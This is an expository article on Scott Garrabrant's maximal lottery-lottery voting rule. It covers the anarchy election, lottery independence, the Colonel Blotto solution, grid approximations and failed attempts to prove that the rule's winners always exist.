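# Maximal lottery-lotteries: Scott Garrabrant's voting rule and the open question of whether its winners always exist

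## The anarchy election: why Garrabrant added a second layer of lotteries

A maximal lottery-lottery is the result of a voting rule that Scott Garrabrant proposed in October 2022 in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. The rule belongs to probabilistic social choice, the part of voting theory that studies elections that can end in a random draw with known odds. It extends an older rule, the maximal lottery, which uses only each voter's ranking of the candidates. Garrabrant's version also uses how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to another.

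Garrabrant conjectured that every election has a maximal lottery-lottery, but could not prove it. A computer-checked proof has since disproved the conjecture by showing that one particular election with three candidates has none. Many elections do have one, though, and a version of the rule that allows only a finite list of lotteries always gives an answer, so the case for the rule is still worth following.

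### Electorates and criteria

An electorate is a probability distribution over voters, each with a utility function that assigns every candidate a number from 0 to 1. A lottery is a probability distribution over candidates, and a voter values it at its expected utility. Garrabrant's *Voting Theory Introduction* (2022), the first post of the series, defines a voting rule as any function from electorates to lotteries. Voting theorists usually consider only rules that use voters' rankings and choose a winner without randomness. Maximal lotteries allow the winner to be chosen at random, and maximal lottery-lotteries also allow the rule to use more than rankings.

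The Condorcet criterion requires that a Condorcet winner, a candidate whom a majority prefers to each other candidate, win with probability 1. Consistency requires that if two electorates separately give the same result, the combined electorate gives that result too. Participation requires that no voter do worse by voting than by staying home. Clones are candidates who sit next to each other in every voter's ranking, and clone independence requires that adding clones of one candidate not change anyone else's chance of winning.

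The first two of these demands conflict. Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that no deterministic rule satisfies both the Condorcet criterion and consistency. Brandl and Brandt note in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) that with three candidates, the conflict already arises among electorates of at most nine voters. Most voting theorists keep the Condorcet criterion and give up consistency. Garrabrant thinks this is a bigger loss than it seems, because nearly every seriously proposed rule satisfies both consistency and participation or neither. A rule that fails participation can make your favourite lose because you turned out to vote for her.

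### Maximal lotteries

Allowing chance removes the conflict. Take two lotteries A and B, draw a candidate a from A and a candidate b from B, and pick a voter v at random. Lottery A dominates lottery B if

P[v(a) > v(b)] ≥ P[v(b) > v(a)],

that is, if the voter is at least as likely to prefer A's draw as B's. A maximal lottery is a lottery that dominates every other lottery.

In an election with five voters, two rank a over b over c, two rank b over c over a, and one ranks c over a over b. Then a beats b by 1 vote (3 to 2), b beats c by 3 votes (4 to 1), and c beats a by 1 vote (3 to 2). Whoever wins, a majority prefers one of the others. The maximal lottery gives a a 3/5 chance of winning and gives b and c 1/5 each. Its average margin against each candidate is zero.

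- Against a: b loses by 1 and c wins by 1, so the average is (1/5)(−1) + (1/5)(+1) = 0.
- Against b: a wins by 1 and c loses by 3, so the average is (3/5)(+1) + (1/5)(−3) = 0.
- Against c: a loses by 1 and b wins by 3, so the average is (3/5)(−1) + (1/5)(+3) = 0.

No candidate can beat a maximal lottery on average, and no other lottery can either, because the margin against a lottery is an average of the margins against its candidates. In a three-way cycle, the maximal lottery gives each candidate a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Candidate a does well here because b beats c by a wide margin, and c is the only candidate who can beat a.

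Such a lottery always exists because of von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. Imagine two players who each choose a candidate. A player's payoff is the fraction of voters who prefer that player's choice minus the fraction who prefer the opponent's. This is a symmetric game with finitely many options in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so the theorem guarantees a mixed-strategy equilibrium, a pair of randomized strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating. Each player's equilibrium strategy is a maximal lottery. Linear programming finds a maximal lottery quickly, and there is only one whenever the number of voters is odd and no voter is indifferent between candidates.

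The Condorcet criterion and consistency both have short proofs. If a Condorcet winner exists, any lottery that sometimes draws someone else loses to that winner on average, so the rule must elect the Condorcet winner with certainty. If a lottery has a margin of at least zero against every rival in each of two electorates, its margin against each rival in the combined electorate is also at least zero, because it is a weighted average of the two separate margins.

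In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015, published in *Econometrica* in 2016), Brandl, Brandt and Seedig proved that only maximal lotteries satisfy both consistency and composition-consistency among probabilistic rules that use rankings and meet some background conditions, such as continuity and a requirement that ties be rare. Composition-consistency is a stronger form of clone independence that also requires clones to divide their joint probability in proportion to what each would get in an election among the clones alone. A second version of the theorem, the one Garrabrant relies on, replaces composition-consistency with ordinary clone independence and the Condorcet criterion.

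The original proof described an electorate by the fraction of voters with each preference, not by the number of voters, and allowed only rational probabilities. Brandl and Brandt proved the result for finite numbers of voters, with a weaker continuity condition and, in the main theorem, real-valued probabilities. They also showed that the theorem needs an unlimited supply of possible candidates, because for any fixed pool of four or more, some other rule satisfies the same axioms.

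Brandl and colleagues cite evidence that most real political elections have a Condorcet winner, whom the rule elects without a draw. When there is none, the draw usually involves few candidates, on average fewer than four in simulations with up to 30. Outside elections, *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposed the rule for training language models on human preferences. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Calmon and colleagues) uses a modified form to compare such models, because the original's results can shift sharply with the mix of people voting.

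### Three voters and no leader

Garrabrant uses a single small election to argue against stopping at maximal lotteries. Three voters must choose one of themselves as leader or have no leader (anarchy). Each voter gets utility 1 from leading and 0 if either of the others leads. Anarchy gives everyone utility ε, where 0 < ε < 1/3.

| Outcome | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 leads | 1 | 0 | 0 |
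| Voter 2 leads | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 3 leads | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anarchy | ε | ε | ε |
| Equal draw among the three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Anarchy beats any would-be leader 2 to 1, because the two voters who would not lead get ε from anarchy and nothing from that leader. Anarchy is therefore the Condorcet winner, and the maximal lottery chooses it with probability 1. Yet all three voters would rather draw straws for the leadership. At ε = 0.1, the draw is worth more than three times as much as anarchy to each of them.

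No other rule based only on rankings would solve this problem. Suppose anarchy were worth 1 − ε to everyone. Each voter would still rank it second, behind leading and ahead of being led, so the rankings would not change. But anarchy would now be worth more than 2/3 and the draw still only 1/3, so anarchy would be the better choice. The rule must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one. Brandl and colleagues record that maximal lotteries are SD-efficient, which means that no other lottery is better for the voters under *every* set of utilities that fits their rankings. The equal draw is better than anarchy under some of those utilities and worse under others, so this guarantee does not settle the choice between them.

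The numbers already allow for life under a hostile rival being far worse than anarchy, since 0 marks a voter's worst outcome and 1 the best. Setting ε below 1/3 means that the voter prefers a one-in-three chance to lead, with a two-in-three risk of being ruled by a rival, to having no leader. The argument doesn't apply to voters who fear rivals too much to accept that gamble, because their ε is higher.

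A harder objection is that once the three have drawn straws, two of them will always wish they had anarchy instead. The example favours the draw only if we go by voters' preferences beforehand and they will then abide by the result. Garrabrant's rule is based on the same view of lotteries throughout.

### What each layer does

A lottery-lottery is a probability distribution over lotteries. The outer draw picks a lottery, and the inner draw picks a candidate from it. The chance of winning that each candidate has after both draws is the output lottery. Let M and N be two lottery-lotteries, and draw a lottery A from M, a lottery B from N and a voter v from the electorate. Then M dominates N if

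P[v(A) > v(B)] ≥ P[v(B) > v(A)],

where v(A) now stands for the voter's *expected* utility from A. A maximal lottery-lottery is one that dominates every other.

The formula looks almost the same as before, but each voter now compares two lotteries instead of two candidates, before anyone knows which candidates the lotteries will produce. This comparison depends on how strongly the voter prefers some candidates to others. However, the rule never adds one voter's utility to another's. It uses only which lottery each voter prefers, so multiplying all of a voter's utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, changes nothing.

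If voters care about expected utility, then for every single lottery in the anarchy election, there is another that a majority prefers. Each lottery below is written as the chances of voters 1, 2 and 3, leaving out anarchy. The equal draw (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) loses 2 to 1 to (1/2, 1/2, 0), because voters 1 and 2 both gain by cutting out voter 3. That split loses to (0, 0.6, 0.4), which is better for voters 2 and 3. This in turn loses to (1/2, 0, 1/2), which voters 1 and 3 prefer. That lottery loses to (0.6, 0.4, 0), which itself loses to (0, 0.6, 0.4), completing a cycle. Whatever the split, two voters can take the third one's share and divide it between them. Adding anarchy does not help, since all three voters would gain by sharing out its probability equally.

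The outer layer randomizes over a cycle of lotteries, as the maximal lottery did over a cycle of candidates in the five-voter example. The inner layer lets voters weigh risks. The rule needs both layers, because without the inner one it is the maximal lottery rule again and anarchy wins, and without the outer one there is often no winner. In the anarchy election, the two layers together give each voter a 1/3 chance of leading and anarchy no chance, though the outer draw has to range over many uneven splits to do this.

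Replacing the outer draw with its output, the equal draw, would leave everyone's final chances the same but change the result of the comparison. The fixed equal draw loses to (1/2, 1/2, 0), while the maximal lottery-lottery with the same output does not, because an opponent cannot know in advance which voter to cut out. Under the older comparison, where voters compare the candidates after the draw, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (1/2, 1/2, 0) tie because a random voter has a 2/9 chance of preferring the first lottery's draw and the same chance of preferring the second's.

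### Lottery independence and the lottery Condorcet criterion

Garrabrant's general argument for the rule rests on a new criterion, lottery independence. Suppose a lottery over the existing candidates is added to the ballot as a candidate in its own right. Voters value it at its expected utility, and if it wins, a draw from it decides the election. A rule satisfies lottery independence if adding such a lottery never changes any original candidate's final chance of winning. If a society is willing to randomize, it is hard to see why the result should depend on whether someone nominated a particular lottery. Maximal lotteries fail this criterion in the anarchy election, because the equal draw beats anarchy 3 to 0 once it is on the ballot. Maximal lottery-lotteries satisfy it almost by construction. The rule amounts to adding every possible lottery to the list of candidates and then finding a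 maximal lottery over the longer list, so adding one more lottery changes nothing.

Garrabrant presents lottery independence as a strengthening of clone independence. That is right for exact duplicates, which every voter values equally, but clones in the usual sense need only be next to each other in each voter's ranking, and the new rule can violate independence of these clones. Suppose two voters prefer b to a and a third prefers a to b, so b wins for certain. Now add b′, a clone of b. Voter 1 values b at 1, b′ at 0.1 and a at 0. Voter 2 values b′ at 1, b at 0.1 and a at 0. Voter 3 values a at 1 and the other two at 0. Any lottery-lottery that mixes only b and b′ now loses to some fixed mix of the two with a small chance of a added. Voter 3 always prefers the new mix because it includes a, and one of the other voters nearly always prefers it too. So a, who had no chance before the clone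 was added, must have some chance in any maximal lottery-lottery afterwards.

The rule also gives up the Condorcet criterion, as the anarchy election requires. Garrabrant replaces it with the lottery Condorcet criterion, under which a candidate who beats every other *lottery* over candidates in a one-on-one vote must win with probability 1. Lottery Condorcet winners are rarer than Condorcet winners, so this criterion is weaker. Anarchy is not a lottery Condorcet winner when ε is below 1/3, because every voter prefers the equal draw. It also fails when ε is between 1/3 and 1/2, because voters 1 and 2 prefer a lottery that splits the leadership between them. Anarchy beats every lottery only when ε is above 1/2.

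Garrabrant normally treats a failure of the Condorcet criterion as a reason to stop reading about a voting rule, but he argues that here the criterion requires the wrong outcome. That seems right to me for the anarchy election, because by the numbers in the table, every voter would prefer an available lottery to the Condorcet winner.

### Consistency, majorities and ballots

At first Garrabrant also claimed that maximal lottery-lotteries satisfy consistency and participation, and that they are the only rule to combine consistency with lottery independence and the lottery Condorcet criterion. His argument for consistency was that the rule is just maximal lotteries over a larger set of candidates, and maximal lotteries are consistent. The whole proposal was labeled a conjecture from the start.

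Garrabrant later withdrew that argument. It is still true that if the same lottery-lottery is maximal for two electorates, it is maximal for the combined electorate. But a voting rule returns only the output lottery, and two electorates can have the same output lottery with different maximal lottery-lotteries. A coin toss between "a for certain" and "b for certain" has the same output as a fixed fifty-fifty lottery between a and b, yet voters treat the two quite differently in a comparison. Garrabrant guesses that the uniqueness claim is false as first written, and that a weaker form of consistency or a stronger form of participation might rescue it. This is a loss for the proposal, since reconciling consistency with Condorcet was the main attraction of maximal lotteries.

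Another objection is that the second layer does not protect a minority from a united majority. If 51% of voters give one candidate 1 and every other candidate 0, that candidate beats every other lottery and wins for certain, whatever the other 49% report. The same is true under maximal lotteries. Random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and elects that voter's favourite, would give the candidate a 51% chance, and other rules also divide the probability of winning in proportion to numbers. Garrabrant thinks the choice depends on context. Majority rule is the natural substitute for a fight that the larger side would surely win, and random dictatorship is the natural substitute for a fight that each side could win with a probability proportional to its strength. A divided majority has less control under the new rule, as the example with b and b′ shows.

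A score-voting ballot would be enough, because one number per candidate determines how much a voter values every lottery. Getting honest numbers is harder. Under score voting, which elects the candidate with the highest total, voters do best to give only 0s and 1s, so their ballots lose the finer information about their preferences. Garrabrant did not know whether the new rule gives a lone voter the same incentive, but pairs of voters can gain by exaggerating. Suppose voters 1 and 2 in the anarchy election each report 1 for both of themselves and 0 for everything else. Every lottery between the two of them then beats every other lottery, so voter 3 has no chance. If the rule breaks the remaining tie evenly, voters 1 and 2 each lead with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3.

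## Two elections with three voters: one solved exactly, one approximated by computer

The post *Open Problem in Voting Theory* (2022) restates Garrabrant's conjecture, that every election has a maximal lottery-lottery, as a question about a game. Alice and Bob each choose a lottery over the candidates without seeing the other's choice. Alice receives the vote-share payoff, which is the fraction of voters who expect more utility from her lottery minus the fraction who expect more from Bob's. Bob receives its negative.

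A lottery-lottery is a mixed strategy in the game, since it chooses at random which lottery to play. It is maximal exactly when its average payoff is at least zero against every opposing strategy. This only needs to be checked against single lotteries, just as a maximal lottery only needs to be checked against single candidates.

### The finite theorem

Suppose the rules allow only lotteries from some finite list D. The minimax theorem then guarantees an equilibrium, as it does for maximal lotteries.

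Both players must break even in equilibrium, because a player who expected a loss could copy the other's strategy and expect zero instead. Bob cannot gain by deviating, so Alice's strategy earns at least zero against every lottery in D and therefore dominates every other lottery-lottery built from D.

This does not prove the conjecture, because any election with two or more candidates has infinitely many lotteries, and infinite games can lack an equilibrium. For example, if two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins, neither has an optimal strategy. No matter how a player randomizes, the opponent can name a number that is almost always larger. Some infinite games do have equilibria, including the one the anarchy election produces.

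### Solving the anarchy election

The players can ignore anarchy, since its value ε to each voter is below the 1/3 that each would get from an equal chance to lead. So each player divides a total probability of 1 among the three voters, and each voter supports the player who offers them more.

This is the Colonel Blotto game, which Émile Borel described in 1921. Two commanders each divide an army among several battlefields, the larger force wins each battlefield, and each commander tries to win as many as possible. Here the battlefields are the voters, and the army is one unit of probability. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, survey the game's uses, including models of campaign spending and computer security.

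Garrabrant observes that any election with finitely many equally weighted voters is a variant of Blotto. Each voter corresponds to a battlefield, and each candidate to a deployment of the army, with the force at each battlefield equal to that voter's utility from the candidate. A lottery corresponds to a weighted average of these deployments. Unlike in ordinary Blotto, the utilities determine which deployments a player may choose.

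The classical solution for three equal battlefields makes each voter's share uniform between 0 and 2/3, while the three shares always sum to 1. Suppose a rival lottery gives the voters utilities y₁, y₂ and y₃. Voter i prefers the rival if the solution has drawn a share below yᵢ. This happens with probability 3yᵢ/2, or with certainty if yᵢ is above 2/3. The average number of voters the rival wins is therefore at most

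(3/2)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) ≤ 3/2,

since no lottery gives the three voters a total utility above 1. Exact ties have probability zero, so the solution wins the other 1.5 voters or more. No rival does better than break even, so this lottery-lottery is maximal.

| Rival lottery | Utilities offered | Voters won on average, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal draw | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.5 |
| Voters 1 and 2 cut out voter 3 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1.5 |
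| Voter 1 leads | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Anarchy | ε, ε, ε | 4.5ε |

The lottery (1/2, 1/2, 0), which beats a fixed equal draw by 2 to 1, only ties with this solution. Making voter 1 leader for certain does worse because a 2/3 share is already enough to win voter 1's vote, and any more gains nothing. Anarchy wins 0.45 voters on average when ε = 0.1, and it would break even only at ε = 1/3, where voters are indifferent between anarchy and the equal draw.

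It remains to find three uniform shares that always sum to 1. Drawing them independently would not work, because the total would usually be too high or too low. Gross and Wagner (1950), in *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, a memorandum written at RAND for the US Air Force, solved this with a geometric construction:

1. Draw an equilateral triangle of height 1. The distances from any point inside it to the three sides sum to 1, so each point represents a lottery, with one voter's share given by the distance to each side.
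2. Inscribe a circle in the triangle. Its radius is 1/3.
3. Place a hemisphere over the circle, choose a point uniformly on its curved surface, and project the point straight down onto the triangle.

Parallel slices of equal thickness cut equal areas from the surface of a sphere. The projected point's distance from any side is therefore uniformly distributed between 0, where the circle touches that side, and 2/3, at the opposite end of the diameter.

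Most of the lotteries it draws are uneven. Half the probability falls in the outer quarter of the disc's area, near splits such as (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). The density is lowest at the equal split in the centre. But each voter's average share is 1/3, so the output lottery is the equal draw.

### Many optimal strategies, one output

The optimal strategy is not unique. Any distribution over splits that makes each of the three shares uniform on [0, 2/3] is an equilibrium strategy, as Kovenock and Roberson state in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games* (2015). They credit Borel and Jean Ville with publishing two such distributions in 1938.

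One solution needs no geometry. It gives voter 1 a share drawn uniformly between 0 and 2/3, then divides the rest so that one of the other two voters, chosen by a coin toss, gets exactly 1/3 more than the other. It uses only the lotteries on two line segments in the triangle. A more general method in Bichler and Ghosh's *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* (2026) reduces to this solution when the budgets and the three battlefields are equal. Weinstein had earlier found another solution confined to a one-dimensional set, in *Two Notes on the Blotto Game*.

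Gross and Wagner also found stranger solutions. One spreads the probability over a regular hexagon inside the triangle, with a density that rises steadily from zero at the centre to a maximum at the edge. Blotto can replace this hexagon with six smaller copies and roll a die to choose among them. He can then replace each copy with six smaller ones, and so on. Each round cuts the total area by a third, and the successive "snowflakes" approach a set with no area.

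Gross and Wagner believed that every solution has uniform shares, but could not prove it. Bichler and Ghosh note that Brian Roberson proved it in 2006. A maximal lottery-lottery also cannot give anarchy any chance, because it would then win fewer than 1.5 voters on average against the uniform solution. So every maximal lottery-lottery for this election has the same output.

### A computer approximation

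The anarchy election is easy to solve partly because every voter is indifferent between the other two leaders and the three shares always sum to 1. Garrabrant also considered an election with three candidates and three voters whose utilities are in general position, meaning without special coincidences such as ties. Garrabrant expects most such elections to have no simple formula for their solution, and used a computer to approximate this one.

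The program allowed only lotteries whose probabilities are multiples of 1/n. With three candidates, these lotteries form a triangular grid of (n+1)(n+2)/2 points. The finite theorem guarantees a solution on any such grid, and linear programming finds it.

The solution on each grid is also unique, because the number of voters is odd and, with utilities in general position, no voter is indifferent between two grid lotteries.

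Ordinary Blotto on a grid is very different because it has many ties. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski, 2024) studies games with an even number of battlefields and an army that can be divided equally among them. It shows that any split that sends no battlefield more than twice its equal share appears in some equilibrium.

Garrabrant reported the outputs for two grids:

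| n | Lotteries on the grid | Output lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 496 | (0.262, 0.415, 0.323) |
| 40 | 861 | (0.263, 0.417, 0.320) |

No candidate's chance of winning changed by more than 0.003. The largest grid Garrabrant tried, n = 45, has 1,081 lotteries, and he ran a standard solver on it for a few minutes. A more serious attempt could surely use a larger grid.

The lottery-lottery that produces the first of these outputs is much less tidy than the three numbers in the output. On the n = 30 grid, 225 of the 496 lotteries have a noticeable probability, and none has more than about 5%. The 225 form broken bands with holes between them. Along one edge of the triangle, where one candidate has no chance, 15 neighbouring lotteries are all in use, but only 7 of the 30 lotteries in the next row are. The solution never uses a lottery that gives that same candidate more than a 60% chance, so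 a large corner of the triangle is empty. The n = 40 solution looks similar.

### The fractal guess

Garrabrant guessed that these grid solutions converge to a maximal lottery-lottery, and that the limit is usually a fractal unless one candidate wins for certain. The informal reasoning is that an equilibrium has to balance many constraints at once. Placing some probability outside the triangle would help, but no lotteries exist there, so the solution is cut off at the boundary. Something inside the triangle then has to change to compensate, which upsets other constraints and leads to further changes farther from the boundary. Garrabrant had seen similar patterns while studying the game of Nim.

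Garrabrant also took Gross and Wagner's memorandum as evidence for the guess that optimal strategies usually have to be fractals. It is weak evidence, because the snowflakes show only that an optimal strategy can be a fractal, and the same game also has the smooth hemisphere solution and the coin-toss solution.

The picture from the n = 30 grid is better evidence, because that grid has only one solution, so there was no smoother one for the solver to find. But the irregularity might come from the grid. An exact solution has to balance the votes among 225 separate lotteries, and small changes in where the grid points fall can change which of two lotteries a voter prefers. A fractal would show new detail at ever smaller scales, and grids of 30 and 40 steps are too coarse and too close in size to test for that.

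### Is the grid version usable now?

Garrabrant argued that the finite theorem makes the rule usable in practice even without a proof of the conjecture, because one can choose a large n and solve the grid version. This procedure does always give an answer. It also elects a lottery Condorcet winner with certainty, because every grid includes the lotteries that give one candidate a certain win. With three candidates, even n = 100 gives only 5,151 lotteries, but the number grows quickly with more candidates. With five candidates and n = 30, there are 46,376 lotteries, and the payoff table has more than two billion entries.

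A bigger limitation is that the guarantee covers only rivals on the grid. In the anarchy election, suppose the players can divide the leadership only into thirtieths. One solution makes each voter's share uniform over the 21 values from 0 to 20/30, and no permitted split beats it. But a rival who can use smaller fractions can offer shares of 10.25/30, 10.25/30 and 9.5/30. These beat 11, 11 and 10 of the 21 values, so the rival wins 32/21 voters on average, or about 1.52. The rival's shares fall between the grid points, so they win outright where a permitted split would sometimes tie. On a grid of nths, where n is a multiple of 3, the rival's advantage over 1.5 is 1.5/(2n + 3) voters, so in this election a finer grid makes it as small as anyone likes.

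A finer grid does not always help. Bichler and Ghosh describe a Blotto game with two equal battlefields in which one player has a budget of 1 and the other has 2/3. They give an exact equilibrium of the grid version in which the weaker player could gain at least 1/12 of the total value, however fine the grid is, by choosing a split halfway between two grid points. Moving half a grid step of budget to the first battlefield is enough to beat one of the stronger player's favourite bids there. Moving a full step would also beat that bid, but would turn a win on the second battlefield into a tie.

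This game is not one of Garrabrant's elections, where Alice and Bob always have the same options. Bichler and Ghosh note that a different equilibrium on the same grid might hold up better. So their example does not prove that the grid rule ever fails in an election, but it shows that an exact solution on a fine grid need not be close to a solution of the full game.

The two outputs do not settle this either. They come from one electorate, and the winning chances can be stable even when a grid solution loses by a large margin to some lottery between the grid points. Even if the grid solutions converge, their limit need not be maximal, and it cannot be maximal in the election that has no maximal lottery-lottery.

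A computer can check any particular grid solution by finding its best rival among all lotteries, on or off the grid. Each voter's preference between a rival and a given grid lottery changes only when the rival crosses a line of indifference. With finitely many voters and grid lotteries, these lines divide the triangle into finitely many regions, and the rival's vote share is constant within each one. Bichler and Ghosh's algorithm uses a similar reduction for Blotto. Garrabrant reported no such check, so it is unknown how badly the n = 30 and n = 40 solutions could lose to a lottery outside their grids.

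## A compromise candidate: why the limit argument fails and which existence theorems come close

A computer-checked proof has refuted Garrabrant's conjecture, so the obvious argument for it must fail in some elections. That argument takes the limit of the grid solutions as the grid becomes infinitely fine. The lotteries over a fixed set of candidates form a compact set, which means roughly that a sequence of them cannot run off to infinity or converge to a point outside the set. Lottery-lotteries also form a compact set, so some subsequence of the grid solutions always converges, but its limit is not always maximal. How the argument fails also shows which elections it works for.

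### Payoffs that jump

A game with compact sets of choices always has a mixed-strategy equilibrium if its payoffs are continuous, but the payoffs in Garrabrant's game are not continuous. Suppose there is one voter, who prefers a to b, and Bob offers a fifty-fifty lottery between them. Alice's payoff is −1 if her lottery picks a with probability 49%, 0 at 50% and 1 at 51%. Because of this jump, the theorem doesn't apply, although this particular game is easy to solve, since both players should offer a for certain.

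Compactness is not enough without continuity. *On the Existence of Equilibria in Discontinuous Games* (Carmona, 2003) discusses a game that Sion and Wolfe published in 1957. Alice names a number x and Bob names a number y, both between 0 and 1. Alice loses 1 if y is above x by less than 1/2, gets 0 if y equals x or x + 1/2, and wins 1 otherwise.

Alice can guarantee an average of 1/3 by choosing 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability. She cannot guarantee more. If she names a number below 1/2 at most a third of the time, Bob can hold her to 1/3 by naming 1. If she does so more often, he can hold her below 1/3 by naming a number just under 1/2 that still exceeds hers more than a third of the time. Bob can hold Alice to 3/7 by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and he cannot hold her to less. A game has a value when the highest average Alice can guarantee equals the lowest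 average Bob can hold her to. Here the two are 1/3 and 3/7, so the game has no value and no equilibrium.

Alice and Bob have different roles in this game and the payoffs do not come from voters, so it is not one of Garrabrant's games. But elections share the feature that Barelli, Govindan and Wilson (2013), in *Competition for a Majority*, identify as the source of the problem. At the ends of the range, a player can escape an unfavourable tie in only one direction. A lottery that elects one candidate for certain is in a similar position, because that candidate's chance of winning can only go down.

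### The withdrawn proof

In the comments on *Open Problem in Voting Theory*, one reader proposed a proof that uses a learning procedure to build a sequence of lottery-lotteries. Each new lottery-lottery maximizes its entropy (how widely it spreads its probability) plus its weighted payoff against all the earlier ones. The weights shrink like 1/√t, where t counts the steps, so the sequence moves more and more slowly.

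Suppose some opponent B kept beating the sequence by an average of ε. After T steps, B's accumulated advantage would be about ε√T, but the procedure limits it to about log T plus the difference between the starting entropy and B's own. Since √T grows faster than log T, B's entropy would have to fall without limit, which is impossible for a fixed B that spreads its probability smoothly.

The proof also needed to cover opponents that do not spread their probability, such as single lotteries. The first version claimed that if any opponent beats a lottery-lottery, a smooth one does too. Another commenter doubted that this holds at the boundary, where some candidates have no chance of winning. If 90% of voters care only about keeping one candidate out, a smooth opponent loses their votes because it always gives that candidate some chance. To fix this step, the revised proof lets the procedure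 first choose which candidates to exclude and then spread probability over the rest.

The last step was to take a limit, and this is what failed. The author found an example with candidates X, Y and Z and these utilities, which one could divide by 3 to fit the usual scale:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Bob plays a sequence of lottery-lotteries. Each gives probability 1/3 to electing X outright and 1/3 to each of two lotteries between Y and Z. Along the sequence, Y's chance falls towards 2/3 in one of these lotteries and rises towards 1/3 in the other. Alice always offers X for certain.

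| Bob's draw | X's result before the limit | X's result at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| X | tie | tie |
| Y with chance near 2/3, otherwise Z | 2 votes to 1 | 2 votes to 0, voter 2 indifferent |
| Y with chance near 1/3, otherwise Z | 2 votes to 1 | 2 votes to 0, voter 3 indifferent |
| Alice's average payoff | 2/9 | 4/9 |

Before the limit, voter 2 slightly prefers Bob's first mixed lottery to X, and voter 3 slightly prefers his second. At the limit, each becomes indifferent, and Alice's payoff doubles.

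The proof fails here because Alice has no lottery near X that earns almost 4/9 before the limit. Late in Bob's sequence, a lottery with a 95% chance of X and a 5% chance of Y wins all three votes against his first mixed lottery and two of three against his second, but it loses 2 to 1 to X. Its average payoff is 3/9, and no other lottery does better. So Bob's limit can lose by 4/9 even though no strategy beats the late members of his sequence by more than 3/9.

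The author withdrew the proof. The example rules out the general principle that the last step relied on, which is that a limit can do no worse than the sequence leading to it. It does not show that the learning procedure would ever produce this sequence, and the procedure probably would not, since X already beats every member of it.

The example isn't a counterexample to the conjecture either, because X, a compromise between voters 2 and 3, beats every other lottery. Suppose a lottery elects X with probability x below 1. Voter 1 prefers a certain win for X to this lottery. The lottery's utilities to voters 2 and 3 add up to 3 + x, which is less than their total of 4 from X, so at least one of them also prefers X. X therefore wins at least two votes, and electing it with certainty is a maximal lottery-lottery.

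### What can beat a limit

Suppose there are finitely many voters and none is indifferent between any two candidates. If M is a limit of solutions on finer and finer grids, then only lotteries that elect one candidate for certain can beat M, as in the compromise election.

To see why, suppose a lottery B gives at least two candidates a chance. We can make two shifted versions of B by moving a little probability from one of these candidates to the other, or the same amount the opposite way. A voter who was indifferent between B and some lottery in M will prefer one shifted version to that lottery, and that lottery to the other version. As the shifts shrink, the average of the two versions' payoffs against M therefore approaches B's payoff. For almost every size of shift, ties with M have probability zero, so the versions' payoffs do not jump in the limit and neither version can beat M, which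 means B cannot beat M either.

This argument fails when B elects a candidate for certain, because there is no opposite move. It still simplifies the problem, because checking whether such a limit is maximal only requires comparing it with each candidate. With three candidates, that means three comparisons instead of infinitely many.

Large electorates with smoothly varying preferences avoid the problem. Suppose that for any two different lotteries, the share of voters who are indifferent between them is zero, as it is when voters' utilities have a continuous density. A commenter on *Open Problem in Voting Theory* stated that every such electorate has a maximal lottery-lottery and sketched a proof that relies on the payoff being continuous. The payoff still jumps when Alice and Bob choose the same lottery, but a short argument deals with this.

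Again let M be a limit of grid solutions, and suppose some lottery B beats it. Since the payoff jumps only when the two lotteries are the same, M must choose B with positive probability. If we shift B slightly towards any other lottery L, the shifted lottery cannot beat M in the limit, by the same reasoning as before. B's payoff against the rest of M is positive, and the shifted lottery's is nearly the same. Against B, the shifted lottery gets exactly what L would get, because a voter who prefers L to B also prefers any step from B towards L. The total cannot be positive, so L must lose to B. This holds for every L, so B beats every other lottery, and always choosing B is maximal.

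So either the limit M is maximal or there is a lottery Condorcet winner, and a solution exists in both cases. An election without a solution must therefore have two lotteries between which a positive share of voters is indifferent. Every election with finitely many voters and at least three candidates has such a pair, since a single voter is a positive share.

### Replies that stay good

Another commenter tried to prove a slightly weaker claim, that for every margin ε above 0, some lottery-lottery never loses by more than ε. This would be enough for most purposes. The commenter reduced the problem to showing that for every opponent N and every ε above 0, some reply M loses by less than ε to N and to every lottery-lottery close enough to N.

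Without the closeness clause, the condition would be trivial, because copying N always gives a tie. Copying may fail once the clause is included, since a slight change to N could break many ties in N's favour.

The reduction works by contradiction:

1. Suppose every lottery-lottery loses by more than ε to some opponent.
2. By the condition, each opponent has a reply that loses by less than ε to everything nearby. Compactness means that a finite list of these replies is enough to cover all opponents.
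3. Let Alice mix only the replies on that list. Her payoff against any fixed opponent then changes continuously with the mixture, so a finite list of opponents is enough to beat every mixture by more than ε.
4. This leaves a finite game, to which the minimax theorem applies. Its value must be below −ε, because some opponent on the list beats each of Alice's mixtures by more than that. But it must also be above −ε, because Alice has a good enough reply to every mixture of those opponents.

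The condition is as strong as the result it proves, because a lottery-lottery that never loses by more than a tiny margin is a stable reply to every opponent at once. The reduction may still help, since it replaces one strategy that must work against every opponent with many that each need to work only in a small neighbourhood, and these may be easier to find. The commenter did not prove that they always exist.

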